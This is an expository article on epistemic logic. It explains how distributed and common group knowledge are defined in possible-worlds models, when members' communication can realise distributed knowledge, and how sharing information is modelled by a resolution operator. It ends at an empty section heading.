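# Group knowledge and distributed knowledge: how a group's knowledge can be defined from its members' evidence

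## Individual, common and distributed knowledge in possible-worlds models

Epistemic logic is the branch of formal logic that deals with knowledge and belief. Its agents may be people, players in a game or processors in a computer network. Logicians study both what each agent knows and what a group knows, which they define in several ways. On one definition, a group knows a fact if every member knows it. A stronger definition also requires every member to know that the others know it, and so on. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the members' combined information implies it, even if no member knows it.

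The usual illustration of distributed knowledge involves two people, called Anne and Bill in *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026). Anne knows some fact p. Bill knows that if p is true, then so is another fact, q. Neither knows q, but q follows from what they know together, so they have distributed knowledge of q.

Under the standard definition, a group always has distributed knowledge of whatever any one of its members knows. Some later definitions, based on evidence that can mislead, do not preserve this principle, even though it seems too obvious to need defending. Understanding why requires the standard account in some detail.

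### Worlds that an agent leaves open

*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) traces the modern subject to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The idea is to describe what an agent knows by what she can exclude. A possible world is one complete way for the facts under discussion to be. An agent's information rules out some worlds and leaves others open, and she knows a statement when it is true in every world left open.

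A possible-worlds model, or Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke, makes this exact. It has three parts: a set of worlds, a relation R_i for each agent i, and a list of which atomic facts hold in which worlds. The relation links world w to world v when agent i, if w were the actual world, could not rule out v. Logicians write K_i φ for "agent i knows φ", and the definition is:

K_i φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every v that R_i links to w.

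A model of Anne and Bill's situation has four worlds, one for each combination of truth values for p and q. Anne, agent a, learns whether p is true. Bill, agent b, learns whether the conditional "if p then q" is true. The conditional is false only where p is true and q is false. Both p and the conditional are true in the actual world, world 1.

| World | a leaves open | b leaves open | Both leave open |
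|---|---|---|---|
| 1: p true, q true (actual) | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 2: p true, q false | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3: p false, q true | 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 4: p false, q false | 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

In world 1, agent a leaves open worlds 1 and 2. Agent a knows p because p holds in both, but does not know q because q fails in world 2. Agent b leaves open worlds 1, 3 and 4. The conditional holds in all three, so b knows it. But q fails in world 4, so b does not know q, and b does not know p either.

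### The principles S4 and S5

How much should one assume about the knower? Logicians usually choose from a short list of principles:

- Closure: K_i(φ → ψ) → (K_i φ → K_i ψ). Whoever knows a conditional and its "if" part also knows its "then" part.
- Truth: K_i φ → φ. Nobody knows a falsehood.
- Positive introspection: K_i φ → K_i K_i φ. Whoever knows something knows that she knows it.
- Negative introspection: ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ. Whoever does not know something knows that she does not.

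Under a further rule, agents know every statement that the logic proves. The system S4 consists of this rule, ordinary propositional logic and the first three principles. Adding negative introspection gives S5.

Each principle about knowledge corresponds to a property of the relation (Baltag and Smets 2025, *Comparing Knowledge*). Truth corresponds to reflexivity, which means that an agent never rules out the world she is in. Positive introspection corresponds to transitivity. In S5 the relation is an equivalence relation, so it divides the worlds into cells, and an agent cannot distinguish worlds within the same cell. In the example, agent a's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and agent b's are {1, 3, 4} and {2}. The example also illustrates negative introspection. In world 1, b does not know q, and she would not know it in worlds 3 or 4 either, so she knows that she does not know q.

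These principles are idealisations. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe a pupil who cannot answer a question at first but can after asking some questions of his own. He apparently knew the answer without knowing that he knew it, contrary to positive introspection. They find negative introspection the most debatable principle, because people often don't notice their ignorance of things they have never heard of. Even closure is demanding, since an agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar must then know what day of the week July 26, 5018 will be.

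S5 is most convincing when an agent's information is like an instrument reading. Suppose a processor can read two variables, x and y, but not a third, z. It cannot distinguish two states that agree on x and y, and agreeing on x and y is an equivalence relation whatever one thinks about introspection. A person who weighs conflicting testimony is much less like an instrument.

### Everyone knows, common knowledge and distributed knowledge

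Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave the now standard list of what it can mean for a group G to know φ. They held that more than one meaning is reasonable and that which one to use depends on the application.

Everyone knows φ, written E φ, when each member knows it. E² φ holds when everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and E³ φ and so on are defined in the same way. Common knowledge, C φ, holds when E^k φ is true for every k. Distributed knowledge, D φ, holds when someone who knew everything that any member knows would know φ.

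All three can be defined from the members' relations between worlds. E uses the union of these relations, so φ must be true in every world that at least one member leaves open. C uses the transitive closure of that union, so φ must be true in every world that can be reached by following any members' links for any number of steps. D uses the intersection, so φ need only be true in the worlds that all the members leave open. The idea is that the group can exclude a world if any one member can.

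In world 1 of the example, the only world that both agents leave open is world 1. Since q is true there, D q holds, although neither K_a q nor K_b q does. In worlds 3 and 4, where p is false, the pair would have distributed knowledge that p is false but not of whether q is true. This is because b's information is a conditional, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true whether or not q is.

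Common knowledge goes the other way. From world 1, agent a's links lead to world 2 and agent b's to worlds 3 and 4, so every world is within reach. The only statements about p and q that are common knowledge are therefore trivial ones such as "p or not p". (The agents do have common knowledge of the set-up. It is true in all four worlds that a knows whether p holds and that b knows whether the conditional holds.)

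If world 2 were actual instead, everyone would know p (E), but p would not be common knowledge (C). Agent b would learn that the conditional is false, which leaves only world 2 open for b, and both agents would know p. But a would still leave open world 1, where b leaves open world 3, and p is false in world 3. So a would not know that b knows p.

Halpern and Moses arranged these notions in a hierarchy, adding S φ for "someone in the group knows φ":

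C φ → … → E^(k+1) φ → E^k φ → … → E φ → S φ → D φ → φ

Most of the hierarchy follows from how many worlds a statement must be true in, since requiring more worlds means fewer statements qualify. Common knowledge requires truth in the most worlds and distributed knowledge in the fewest. Distributed knowledge is described as both weak and strong, in compatible senses. Halpern and Moses call it the weakest state in the hierarchy because it takes the least for a fact to qualify, while van Ditmarsch and colleagues call it stronger than any individual's knowledge because it covers more facts.

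The levels of group knowledge all coincide in a computer whose processors know only what is in one shared memory. Halpern and Moses show that the levels differ once each processor has its own memory, and that the differences matter for action. They use the puzzle of the muddy children, who can see one another's foreheads but not their own. Suppose that only Alice and Bob are muddy. Everyone then knows that at least one forehead is muddy. But Alice does not know that Bob knows this, because she thinks that she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. If their father now announces that at least one child is muddy, he tells them something they all knew already, but the announcement makes it common knowledge. When he then asks repeatedly whether any child can prove that she is muddy, Alice and Bob can work out that they are, which they could never do without the announcement.

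### The axioms of distributed knowledge and the wise man

Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, give a compact list of the laws of D. When the members' own knowledge obeys S5, so does D:

- D_G(φ → ψ) → (D_G φ → D_G ψ)
- D_G φ → φ
- ¬D_G φ → D_G ¬D_G φ

Positive introspection, D_G φ → D_G D_G φ, follows from the rest. Two further axioms connect groups with individuals and with one another:

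- K_i φ ↔ D_{i} φ: a group of one knows what its only member knows.
- D_G φ → D_H φ whenever G is part of H: distributed knowledge grows with the group.

With these axioms, we can derive the conclusion about q without a table of worlds. Agent a knows p, so the pair has distributed knowledge of p. Agent b knows that if p then q, so the pair has distributed knowledge of that too. By the closure axiom, the pair has distributed knowledge of q. Together with the S5 principles for individuals, the axioms are complete, meaning that they suffice to prove every statement in the language of K and D that is true in all S5 models. Two teams of logicians published proofs of completeness in 1992.

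*Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values* (2025) lists an axiom called Group-Monotonicity, which says that whatever a group has distributed knowledge of, any larger group containing it does too. The axiom holds because each new member adds a relation to the intersection, which can remove worlds but never add any. The argument does not use introspection, and Baltag and Smets derive the principle for models in which knowledge need only be true.

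Adding a member to a group does not always increase its distributed knowledge. In one of their examples, a closed box contains a penny and a quarter. Alice knows which way up the penny lies, Bob knows which way up the quarter lies, and Charles knows only whether the two coins match. Any two of them have distributed knowledge of which way up both coins lie, so the third adds nothing.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggest thinking of the knower described by the axioms as a wise man who has been told what each member of the group knows and who reasons at least as well as they do. Halpern and Moses define distributed knowledge more technically, as the knowledge of an imaginary agent whose view of the system combines the views of all the members. The wise man is a natural counterpart to the "any fool" whom the computer scientist John McCarthy used to explain common knowledge. Crescenzi (2023),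 in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection*, treats the two figures as limits, so that a group knows at least what is common knowledge among its members and at most what is distributed knowledge among them.

Crescenzi also shows that when introspection fails, the wise man can know things that the intersection definition does not count as distributed knowledge. A simple example has two worlds and two people, Carol and Bob. Carol reasons perfectly but can never distinguish the worlds. Bob recognises the first world when he is in it, but in the second he considers both possible and does not realise that his uncertainty proves he is not in the first. In the second world, both people therefore consider both worlds possible, so by the intersection definition they have no distributed knowledge of which world they are in. But if Bob tells Carol everything he knows, she can infer that they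 are in the second world, because he would have recognised the first.

The example depends on Carol learning from what Bob does not know as well as from what he does, but that seems a fair reading of having complete knowledge of what each member knows. Crescenzi proves that the discrepancy disappears when all members are fully introspective, so the wise-man reading is safe in S5 but doubtful in weaker logics.

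### Where the idea and its names come from

The idea that a society's knowledge is scattered among its members is older than the logic of distributed knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek made it central to his argument against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) wrote that the knowledge an economy needs exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate individuals. No single mind ever has all of it, and he argued that prices let people act on it anyway. His account is very different from the formal definition, which intersects the members' accessibility relations to model what a wise man with all their knowledge would know, whereas Hayek thought such a person could not exist.

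The philosopher Risto Hilpinen gave a more formal treatment in *Remarks on Personal and Impersonal Knowledge* (1977). He studied what he called impersonal knowledge, which people report with "it is known that p", without naming a knower. He started from Bernard Williams's remark that if something is known then surely somebody must know it, an apparent platitude that Williams himself found to have very counter-intuitive consequences. In a note, Hilpinen restricts joint knowledge to what follows by deduction from what the group knows. Pooled evidence may also support a new conclusion inductively, without proving it, but on his account nobody knows that conclusion until someone draws it.

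Halpern and Moses rediscovered the notion in work on computer networks, first presented in 1984, and made it popular. They needed it to describe situations such as deadlock, in which processors wait for one another and none can proceed. The processors together may have enough information to establish that they are deadlocked, even though none of them knows it. A detection algorithm turns this distributed knowledge into knowledge that some processor has. Halpern and Moses first called the notion "implicit knowledge", but changed the name because others were using that phrase for something else.

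Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, note that the term "distributed knowledge" is not fully standard, and that "group knowledge", "collective knowledge" and "implicit knowledge" are also used for it. When Baltag and Smets write of a group's knowledge, they mean its distributed knowledge, and the title of *Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values* uses "group knowledge" in the same way. In *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014), however, "group knowledge" is a broader notion, which includes everything the group has distributed knowledge of and can include more. It is safer to use "group knowledge" as the general term and "distributed knowledge" for the notion defined by intersection.

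### Two questions that the intersection leaves open

Members can sometimes reach this knowledge by communicating. If Anne and Bill tell each other what they know, both will know q. *Learning What Others Know* (2021) describes sharing as a way to "resolve" distributed knowledge into common knowledge. But the intersection depends only on which worlds each member can exclude, and a member may be able to exclude a world without being able to express the difference in words. Sharing also changes what people know, so a true statement about their ignorance can become false. Ågotnes and Wáng therefore regard it as a misconception that distributed knowledge is whatever the members could come to know by communicating.

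The axiom D_G φ → φ holds because no member ever rules out the actual world, which therefore remains in every intersection. If the members' information may be false, a member may rule out the actual world, and the definition can fail. Suppose that a has correctly learned p, but somebody has convinced b that p is false. Then a leaves open worlds 1 and 2, b leaves open worlds 3 and 4, and there is no world that both leave open. Every statement is trivially true throughout an empty set of worlds, so by the intersection definition the pair "knows" both that q is true and that q is false. Growth with the group still holds, since the pair knows everything that a knows, but only because the pair "knows" every statement. Hayek's individuals, whose bits of knowledge frequently contradict each other, would often be in this position.

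## Distributed knowledge compared with what members could tell each other

Anne and Bill can turn their distributed knowledge of q into something they both know by saying one sentence each. In the 1990s, the Utrecht University computer scientists van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer showed in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed* that the intersection definition does not guarantee that every group can do this, however long its members talk.

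Van der Hoek and colleagues' motivating example is a team working on P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. One researcher has proved a lemma, another has proved a second lemma, and a third has proved that the two together imply P ≠ NP. If they meet at a conference, they can assemble the proof. Van der Hoek and colleagues doubt that the result would be distributed over the group at all if nothing the researchers could say to each other would produce the proof. They also question whether group knowledge is of any use if the members can never make it explicit.

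### The principle of full communication

To make this precise, take the basic language of epistemic logic, which has atomic facts, "not", "and" and K_i for each agent, but no D. The members' knowledge at a world can then be represented by the set of all sentences of this language that at least one of them knows there. The principle of full communication is:

If D φ is true at a world, then φ follows logically from the sentences that the members know at that world, taken together.

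A group's full-communication knowledge is whatever follows from the sentences its members know. All of it is also distributed knowledge, because a sentence that a member knows is true in every world she leaves open. It is therefore true in every world that all the members leave open, and so is anything that follows from such sentences together. The remaining question is whether distributed knowledge can include more.

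The words "at that world" limit the principle to one situation at a time, which avoids a problem with earlier formulations. Van der Hoek and colleagues first tried to state the requirement in terms of what can be proved from a set of premises. Of the 64 versions they tried, 49 made the requirement hold for trivial reasons and the rest made it fail. The most sensible version fails when, for example, the only premise is that either a knows p or b knows p. Together, a and b then have distributed knowledge of p. But we cannot choose one sentence for a and one for b that they know in every such situation and that together imply p, because either of them may be the one who knows p. In any particular situation, suitable sentences are easy to find.

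### Two coins and no word for "heads"

The principle fails even in a model with four worlds. One such model is the earlier example of the box with a penny and a quarter, but without Charles. Agent a sees only the penny and agent b sees only the quarter. The only atomic fact in the language, p, is that the coins match, so the language has no word for heads or tails.

| World | Penny, quarter | p | a leaves open | b leaves open | Both leave open |
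|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | heads, heads | true | w1, s1 | w1, s2 | w1 |
| w2 | tails, tails | true | w2, s2 | w2, s1 | w2 |
| s1 | heads, tails | false | w1, s1 | w2, s1 | s1 |
| s2 | tails, heads | false | w2, s2 | w1, s2 | s2 |

At w1, agent a cannot rule out s1 and agent b cannot rule out s2, so neither knows whether the coins match. The only world they both leave open is w1, where p is true, so D p holds at w1.

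The agents could not tell each other anything in the basic language that distinguishes w1 from w2, or s1 from s2, because no sentence of that language does. The sentence p does not, and combining sentences with "not" and "and" cannot introduce a difference. Adding K_a or K_b cannot introduce one either, because in every world each agent leaves open exactly one world where the coins match and one where they don't. So if φ has the same truth value at w1 and w2, and the same truth value at s1 and s2, then K_a φ has the same truth value in all four worlds, and so does K_b φ.

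Any sentence that a knows at w1 must be true at w1 and s1, and therefore at w2 and s2. The same goes for b. So at w1 each agent knows only the sentences that are true in all four worlds, and neither can tell the other anything new. Those sentences do not imply p, since they are all true at s1, where p is false.

The original counterexample had six worlds. Van der Hoek and colleagues credit Mark Ryan with noticing that four are enough, but they kept the larger model. In the smaller one, the pair has distributed knowledge of every true sentence, and they did not want to suggest that the counterexample depends on this.

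### Bisimulation

The comparison of w1 with w2 is a simple case of a general method for showing that a language cannot distinguish two worlds. A bisimulation is a relation that pairs worlds in one model with worlds in another, or in the same one. Whenever it pairs w with w′, three conditions must hold:

- Atoms: the same atomic facts are true at w and w′.
- Forth: for each agent i and each world v that i leaves open at w, there is a world v′ that i leaves open at w′ and that is paired with v.
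- Back: the same is true with the two models exchanged.

Paired worlds are bisimilar, and they satisfy the same sentences of the basic language.

We can use this to collapse the coin model. We merge w1 and w2 into one world u, where the coins match, and s1 and s2 into one world v, where they do not. At each world of the new model, both agents leave open u and v. Pairing w1 and w2 with u, and s1 and s2 with v, gives a bisimulation. For example, at w1, a leaves open w1 and s1, which are paired with u and v.

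But D p is true at w1 and false at u, because at u neither agent can rule out v. So bisimilar worlds can differ in what is distributed knowledge. One can read the two-world model as a case where nobody has looked at either coin, and the four-world model as a case where each agent has seen one coin. The basic language cannot express this difference.

Logicians usually treat bisimilar models as descriptions of the same situation, so some of them saw this as a fault in the intersection definition. In *Bisimulations on Planet Kripke*, Gerbrandy (1999) chose a framework that ignores differences between bisimilar models and gave some evidence that this is harmless. He also introduced "combined knowledge", which is very similar but not identical to distributed knowledge. In *Contraction Semantics for Distributed Knowledge*, Roelofsen and Wang (2005) proposed taking the intersection only after merging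 all bisimilar worlds. They proved that in finite models, a group then has distributed knowledge of exactly what follows from the sentences its members know. Under their definition, the two agents with the coins do not have distributed knowledge of p.

The opposite remedy keeps distributed knowledge and changes the standard for when two models are equivalent. Roelofsen (2005), in *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics*, defined collective bisimulation, which requires the forth and back conditions to hold for the worlds that each group leaves open as well as for those that each agent leaves open. This rules out pairing w1 with u, because the two agents together leave open one world at w1 and two at u. The same sentences are true at collectively bisimilar worlds, including sentences with D.

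Merging worlds that are collectively bisimilar can destroy information. Collective bisimulation pairs w1 with w2, and s1 with s2, but merging each pair produces the two-world model, which is not collectively bisimilar to the original. Wang and Fang (2026) nevertheless adapted the notion in *Uniform Interpolation in Distributed Knowledge Modal Logics* to prove, for six logics with D, that every sentence has a strongest consequence that does not mention a given atomic fact.

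### Models in which the principle holds

Adding an atomic sentence h, "the penny shows heads", to the language solves the coin problem. Agent a can then say h. Agent b still has no word for the side that the quarter shows, but can say that the coins match if and only if the penny shows heads. Together these sentences imply p.

Van der Hoek and colleagues proved a general version of this. A model is distinguishing if, for any two of its worlds, some sentence is true in one and false in the other. The principle of full communication holds in every finite distinguishing model. For each world in such a model, there is a sentence true only in that world, formed by using "and" to join sentences that each rule out one of the other worlds. Joining several of these sentences with "or" gives a sentence true in exactly the corresponding worlds. Each member i can therefore state a sentence β_i that is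 true in exactly the worlds she leaves open. If the group has distributed knowledge of φ, then φ is true wherever all the β_i are true. So the conditional "if all the β_i, then φ" is true throughout the model, and every member knows it. Together, the β_i and this conditional imply φ.

Both conditions are needed. The coin model is a counterexample that is finite but not distinguishing. For a counterexample that is distinguishing but infinite, van der Hoek and colleagues suggested a model but warned that its relation for the group might not be the exact intersection of the members' relations. The infinite row of coins described below is a cleaner example.

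According to Roelofsen, the problem with the coin model is that an agent can exclude a world without knowing any sentence that is false there. Everything that agent a knows at w1 is also true at w2 and s2, but a has ruled out those two worlds by looking at the penny. He calls a model tight if this never happens, so that every agent leaves open all worlds in which everything she knows is true. He also uses a condition called saturation, which ensures that the model contains enough worlds: if a set of sentences is consistent with what an agent knows, then she leaves open a world in which they are all true.

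The principle holds in every model that is tight and saturated. Suppose φ does not follow from what the members know. Then "not φ" is consistent with all the sentences they know. By saturation, one member leaves open a world where "not φ" and all those sentences are true. By tightness, every other member leaves that world open too, so the group does not have distributed knowledge of φ.

Finite distinguishing models are all tight and saturated, but some other models also satisfy the principle. Roelofsen reports that Gerbrandy had shown the principle to hold whenever each agent has sentences that separate the worlds she leaves open from those that only other agents leave open. Roelofsen found the exact condition, which is that any sentence consistent with everything the members of a group know is true in some world that they all leave open. He calls models that meet this condition full communication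 models. The condition nearly restates the principle. Tightness and saturation cover fewer models but are more informative, because one can check them for one agent at a time.

### Twelve definitions

Even if members share information only by speaking, it's not obvious what rules their conversation should follow. Galimullin and Kuijer compared 12 definitions of distributed knowledge that differ in whether members share sentences or information in some other way, how much they share, in what order, and whether all of them or only one must learn φ.

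| What each member shares | Order | Who must learn φ | Number of definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, without using sentences | Does not apply | One or all | 2 |
| One sentence | All at once, or in turn | One or all | 4 |
| A set of sentences, possibly infinite | All at once, in an ordinary infinite sequence, or in a sequence that can continue after infinitely many steps | One or all | 6 |

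The definitions have no separate option for stating several sentences, because "and" can join any finite number of sentences into one. Members may state only what they know when they speak. In all 12 definitions, members must learn that φ was true before they spoke, because speaking can make φ false.

The sentences that members share must not contain D, because the definition would then be circular. Galimullin and Kuijer describe a model with six worlds where the circular definition would not settle whether D p is true. If we count D p as true in one particular world, the agents can use that sentence to tell the worlds apart, and can then say enough to establish p. If we count it as false, nothing they can say establishes p, so D p stays false.

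The two definitions that don't use sentences are both equivalent to the standard one. Each member ends up considering possible exactly the worlds in the intersection, so if one of them learns φ, they all do.

### Why the single-sentence definitions coincide

The four definitions with one sentence each are also equivalent. Galimullin and Kuijer's proofs rely on conditional sentences like Bill's "if p then q".

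Suppose that all members speak at the same time, each member i stating a sentence ψ_i, and that only one member, x, learns φ. Before anyone spoke, x knew that φ is true if all the ψ_i are. So x could have stated this conditional together with ψ_x, and then everyone would have learned φ. The same change works when members take turns.

Taking turns makes no difference either. If Anne says p and Bill then works out q and says it, he could instead have said "if p then q" when Anne spoke. In general, a member who can state ψ_i only after hearing earlier sentences knew from the start that if those sentences are true, then so is ψ_i. If all the members state these conditionals at once, the original sentences can still be derived one by one, starting with the first speaker's, which has no condition.

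The remaining step is to show that these four definitions amount to full-communication knowledge. If sharing the sentences ψ_i leads everyone to conclude φ, then each member knows her own ψ_i and the conditional "if all the ψ_i, then φ". Together these sentences imply φ, so φ follows from what the members know.

For the other direction, suppose that φ follows from all the sentences that members know. There are infinitely many of these, but each member may state only one. The proof therefore needs compactness, a property of the basic language which ensures that if a set of sentences implies a conclusion, some finite part of the set does too. So φ follows from finitely many of the known sentences. Each of these can be assigned to a member who knows it, and each member can join hers with "and" to form a single sentence.

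Compactness fails once the language includes common knowledge. The infinite list "everyone knows p", "everyone knows that everyone knows p", and so on implies that p is common knowledge, but no finite part of the list does. Galimullin and Kuijer note that the equivalence between distributed knowledge and full-communication knowledge no longer holds in that language.

### Infinitely many sentences

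Allowing infinitely many sentences makes a difference even in the basic language. Suppose there is an infinite row of pairs of coins, and this time the language has an atomic sentence for each coin. Agent a sees the first coin in each pair and b sees the second. Another atomic sentence, r, is true exactly when every pair matches. Both agents know this rule, and in fact all the coins show tails.

If each of them can state an infinite set of sentences, they can describe all their coins, and both then learn r. One sentence each is not enough, because a sentence can mention only finitely many coins. Whatever they say, a still cannot rule out worlds where b's coin differs in some pair that nobody mentioned. Galimullin and Kuijer prove this with a bisimulation restricted to the atomic facts mentioned. Since any two worlds in the model differ on some atomic fact, this is also the promised example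 of an infinite, distinguishing model in which the principle of full communication fails.

The agents could learn r by hearing infinitely many of the sentences they know, even though r does not follow from all those sentences together. This is because they would also use the rule for r, which no sentence of the basic language can express. A listener can combine this background information with what she hears, but full-communication knowledge leaves it out.

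With infinite sets, it also matters who must learn φ. Suppose that r is instead true when the number of pairs that differ is even. Agent b knows this, but a thinks r may be true when the number is odd. If they describe their coins at the same time, b learns r but a does not. Agent b cannot put the rule into a sentence, and cannot announce r either, because b did not know r before they spoke.

If the conversation can continue after infinitely many steps, agent b can hear about all of a's coins, work out r and say so. This is why the distinction between one member learning φ and all of them learning it disappears when sequences can have any length. An ordinary infinite sequence is not long enough, because only finitely many sentences come before any given one, so conditionals can again replace taking turns.

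Longer conversations can also establish facts that no member could learn from simultaneous statements. In another example from Galimullin and Kuijer, agent a knows infinitely many basic facts. Agents b and c each have a private rule, inexpressible in the language, for working out further facts from these. The answer to a final question depends on both sets of results. At first b and c have nothing informative to say. After agent a has reported infinitely many facts, they can apply their rules, but they need another infinite round to report the results.

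So the 12 definitions reduce to five different notions. From the hardest to satisfy to the easiest, they are:

1. Each member states one sentence (full-communication knowledge).
2. Each member states a set of sentences, at once or in an ordinary infinite sequence, and all must learn φ.
3. The same, but only one member must learn φ.
4. Members state sentences in a sequence of any length.
5. Members share information without using sentences (the standard definition).

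Even the longest conversation can achieve less than the intersection. In the example of the two coins in the box, the agents know nothing informative that they can say.

Under the second definition in the list, adding a member to a group can remove some of its distributed knowledge. In the earlier example of the infinite row of coins, only b knows the rule that an even number makes r true. Suppose a new agent d sees the same coins as a but also knows the rule. If b and d describe their coins, both learn r, so they have distributed knowledge of r. The group of a, b and d does not, because a still cannot learn the rule. This larger group has no less information than b and d do, but the definition requires every member to learn r at once. The other four notions avoid this problem, because under them a new member who says nothing informative cannot prevent the others from succeeding.

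### Information held and information expressible

Roelofsen (2005), in *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited*, argued that whether the two agents with the coins have distributed knowledge that the coins match depends on what language they speak. When they talk to each other, they need not be limited to the formal language a logician uses to describe them. If a and b are ordinary people, they can say "heads", so they have distributed knowledge of p even though the logician left that word out. If they can communicate only in the basic language, they do not have it.

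Roelofsen also asked what it means for an agent to distinguish two worlds. If distinguishing them includes recognising differences that the agent cannot put into words, the four-world model makes sense. But if only differences that the agent can express in the language count, the model is wrong, because it represents a as able to tell w1 from w2. The two definitions agree once we exclude such models and those with too few worlds.

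This seems the right way to settle the matter, and it explains why both definitions are still used. Ågotnes and Wáng favor the definition based on the information members hold. They assume that if one agent can tell two worlds apart, some mechanism would let the others do so too, but they don't specify it. Galimullin and Kuijer mention that members might use a richer language, point at the worlds they consider impossible, or merge their databases or neural networks.

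The case for counting only expressible information is strongest when the question is what the members can achieve by talking, as it is for the researchers at their conference. A proof that nobody could put together from their statements would not help them. But full-communication knowledge changes whenever the vocabulary does, even if nobody has learned anything about the coins. The intersection definition avoids this and is also better understood. When Galimullin and Kuijer made their comparison, it was the only one of the five notions with a known complete set of axioms.

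## What a group knows after its members share everything

Suppose that p is true, that agent 2 knows whether p is true, and that agent 1 does not. There are then two worlds, the actual one, where p is true, and another where p is false. Agent 1 leaves both open and agent 2 leaves open only the actual one, so the actual world is the only one they both leave open. The sentence "p is true, and agent 1 does not know p" is true there, so the two agents have distributed knowledge of it under the intersection definition.

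Yet they can never both know it. If agent 1 knew the sentence, she would know p, since p is part of it. But then the other part, that she doesn't know p, would be false, and nobody can know a falsehood. Agent 2 knows the sentence at first, but if he tells agent 1, it stops being true. Philosophers call this kind of sentence a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore, who noticed that it is odd to assert something and add that one doesn't believe it.

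The agents with the two coins lacked the words they needed, but agent 2 could express this sentence. Ågotnes and Wáng explain that the difficulty comes from timing, because D φ requires φ to be true in the relevant worlds of the original model, before anyone has shared anything. So D(p ∧ ¬K_1 p) means that the pair's combined information implies that p was true and that agent 1 did not know it. A third party who has heard everything from both of them can know this, as long as he doesn't tell agent 1.

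### Sharing as a change of the model

To describe what is true afterwards, Ågotnes and Wáng add an operator R_G, where R stands for resolution. R_G φ means that φ is true after the members of G have shared all their information with one another. To evaluate R_G φ at a world, we change the model and then check φ at the same world. The worlds and the atomic facts stay as they were, and only the relations change:

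- Each member of G now leaves open exactly the worlds that all the members of G left open before.
- Everyone else leaves open the same worlds as before.

In the example, agent 1 leaves open only the actual world after resolution, so she knows p and the Moore sentence is false.

The definition applies the change at every world, so everyone knows that the members of G have shared their information, although outsiders do not learn what they told each other. Ågotnes and Wáng compare this to a meeting in a closed room that everyone can see taking place. The definition does not specify how the members share their information.

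### Removing R from a sentence

Five laws, called reduction axioms, describe how R interacts with the rest of the language:

- Atoms: R_G p ↔ p
- Negation: R_G ¬φ ↔ ¬R_G φ
- Conjunction: R_G(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (R_G φ ∧ R_G ψ)
- Overlapping groups: R_G D_H φ ↔ D_{G∪H} R_G φ, if G and H have a member in common
- Disjoint groups: R_G D_H φ ↔ D_H R_G φ, if they do not

The axiom for atoms holds because sharing changes what people know but not the facts. If someone in H also belongs to G, she brings to H everything that the members of G knew, so H's combined information after the sharing is the combined information that G and H had before. If nobody in H belongs to G, the members of H rule out no new worlds. Individual knowledge is the case where H has one member.

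Each axiom moves R further into the sentence, until it stands in front of an atomic fact and disappears. We can use them to find out whether agent 2 will still know the Moore sentence after sharing. Both agents take part, so R and D need no subscripts here:

1. R K_2(p ∧ ¬K_1 p)
2. D R(p ∧ ¬K_1 p), by the axiom for overlapping groups
3. D(R p ∧ R ¬K_1 p), by the axiom for conjunction
4. D(p ∧ ¬R K_1 p), by the axioms for atoms and negation
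5. D(p ∧ ¬D R p), by the axiom for overlapping groups
6. D(p ∧ ¬D p), by the axiom for atoms

All six lines are equivalent, and the last can never be true because it would require the pair to have distributed knowledge of p and distributed knowledge that they lack distributed knowledge of p. So agent 2 cannot know the Moore sentence after sharing.

The sentence p ∧ ¬K_1 p can still be true after the pair shares everything. The same steps reduce R(p ∧ ¬K_1 p) to p ∧ ¬D p, which is true whenever p is true and the pair's combined information does not imply it. So Ågotnes and Wáng are not quite right to call R(p ∧ ¬K_1 p) inconsistent.

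Agent 2 therefore loses knowledge by sharing, but only because what he knew has become false. Resolution never adds to the worlds that anyone considers possible, so nobody loses knowledge of a plain fact such as p. Sharing fallible evidence, however, can destroy knowledge of plain facts too.

There is no axiom for one R directly in front of another, but we can remove the inner one first. The order in which members share matters. If a and b share before b and c do, c gets a's information but a does not get c's. If b and c share first, a gets c's information but c does not get a's. Neither order is equivalent to all three sharing at once.

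### When distributed knowledge becomes common knowledge

After the members of G have shared, they all leave open the same worlds. The union of their relations is then the same as the intersection. Following links for several steps leads to no further worlds, because the relations are transitive. So whatever the members have distributed knowledge of is now common knowledge among them. When all the agents share, this is true of everyone. For any group that shares, Ågotnes and Wáng prove:

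R_G C_G φ ↔ D_G R_G φ

A group will have common knowledge of φ after sharing if and only if its members had distributed knowledge beforehand that φ would be true after sharing. For an atomic fact p, this simplifies to R_G C_G p ↔ D_G p. Anne and Bill's distributed knowledge of q therefore becomes common knowledge, but distributed knowledge of a Moore sentence does not, because sharing makes the sentence false.

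If nobody in a different group H took part in the sharing, R and C change places for common knowledge in H, as R and D do for distributed knowledge. Partly overlapping groups are harder. Suppose that a and b share, and we want to know what is then common knowledge between b and c. We have to follow chains of links in which each step leads to a world that c leaves open or to a world that both a and b left open before sharing. No operator introduced so far describes these chains. The original common knowledge of b and c uses b's old links, which reach too many worlds. Sentences such as D_{a,b} K_c D_{a,b} φ each describe chains of a fixed length, so we would need infinitely many of them.

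Ågotnes and Wáng therefore kept R in front of C and added a special proof rule. *Learning What Others Know* reports a gap in their argument that the resulting system is complete. Their rule relies on what each member of H knew individually before the sharing, even though a member who took part will also have the others' information. It never leads to a false conclusion, but it seems too weak to prove every truth. The replacement rule uses distributed knowledge instead.

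### Common distributed knowledge

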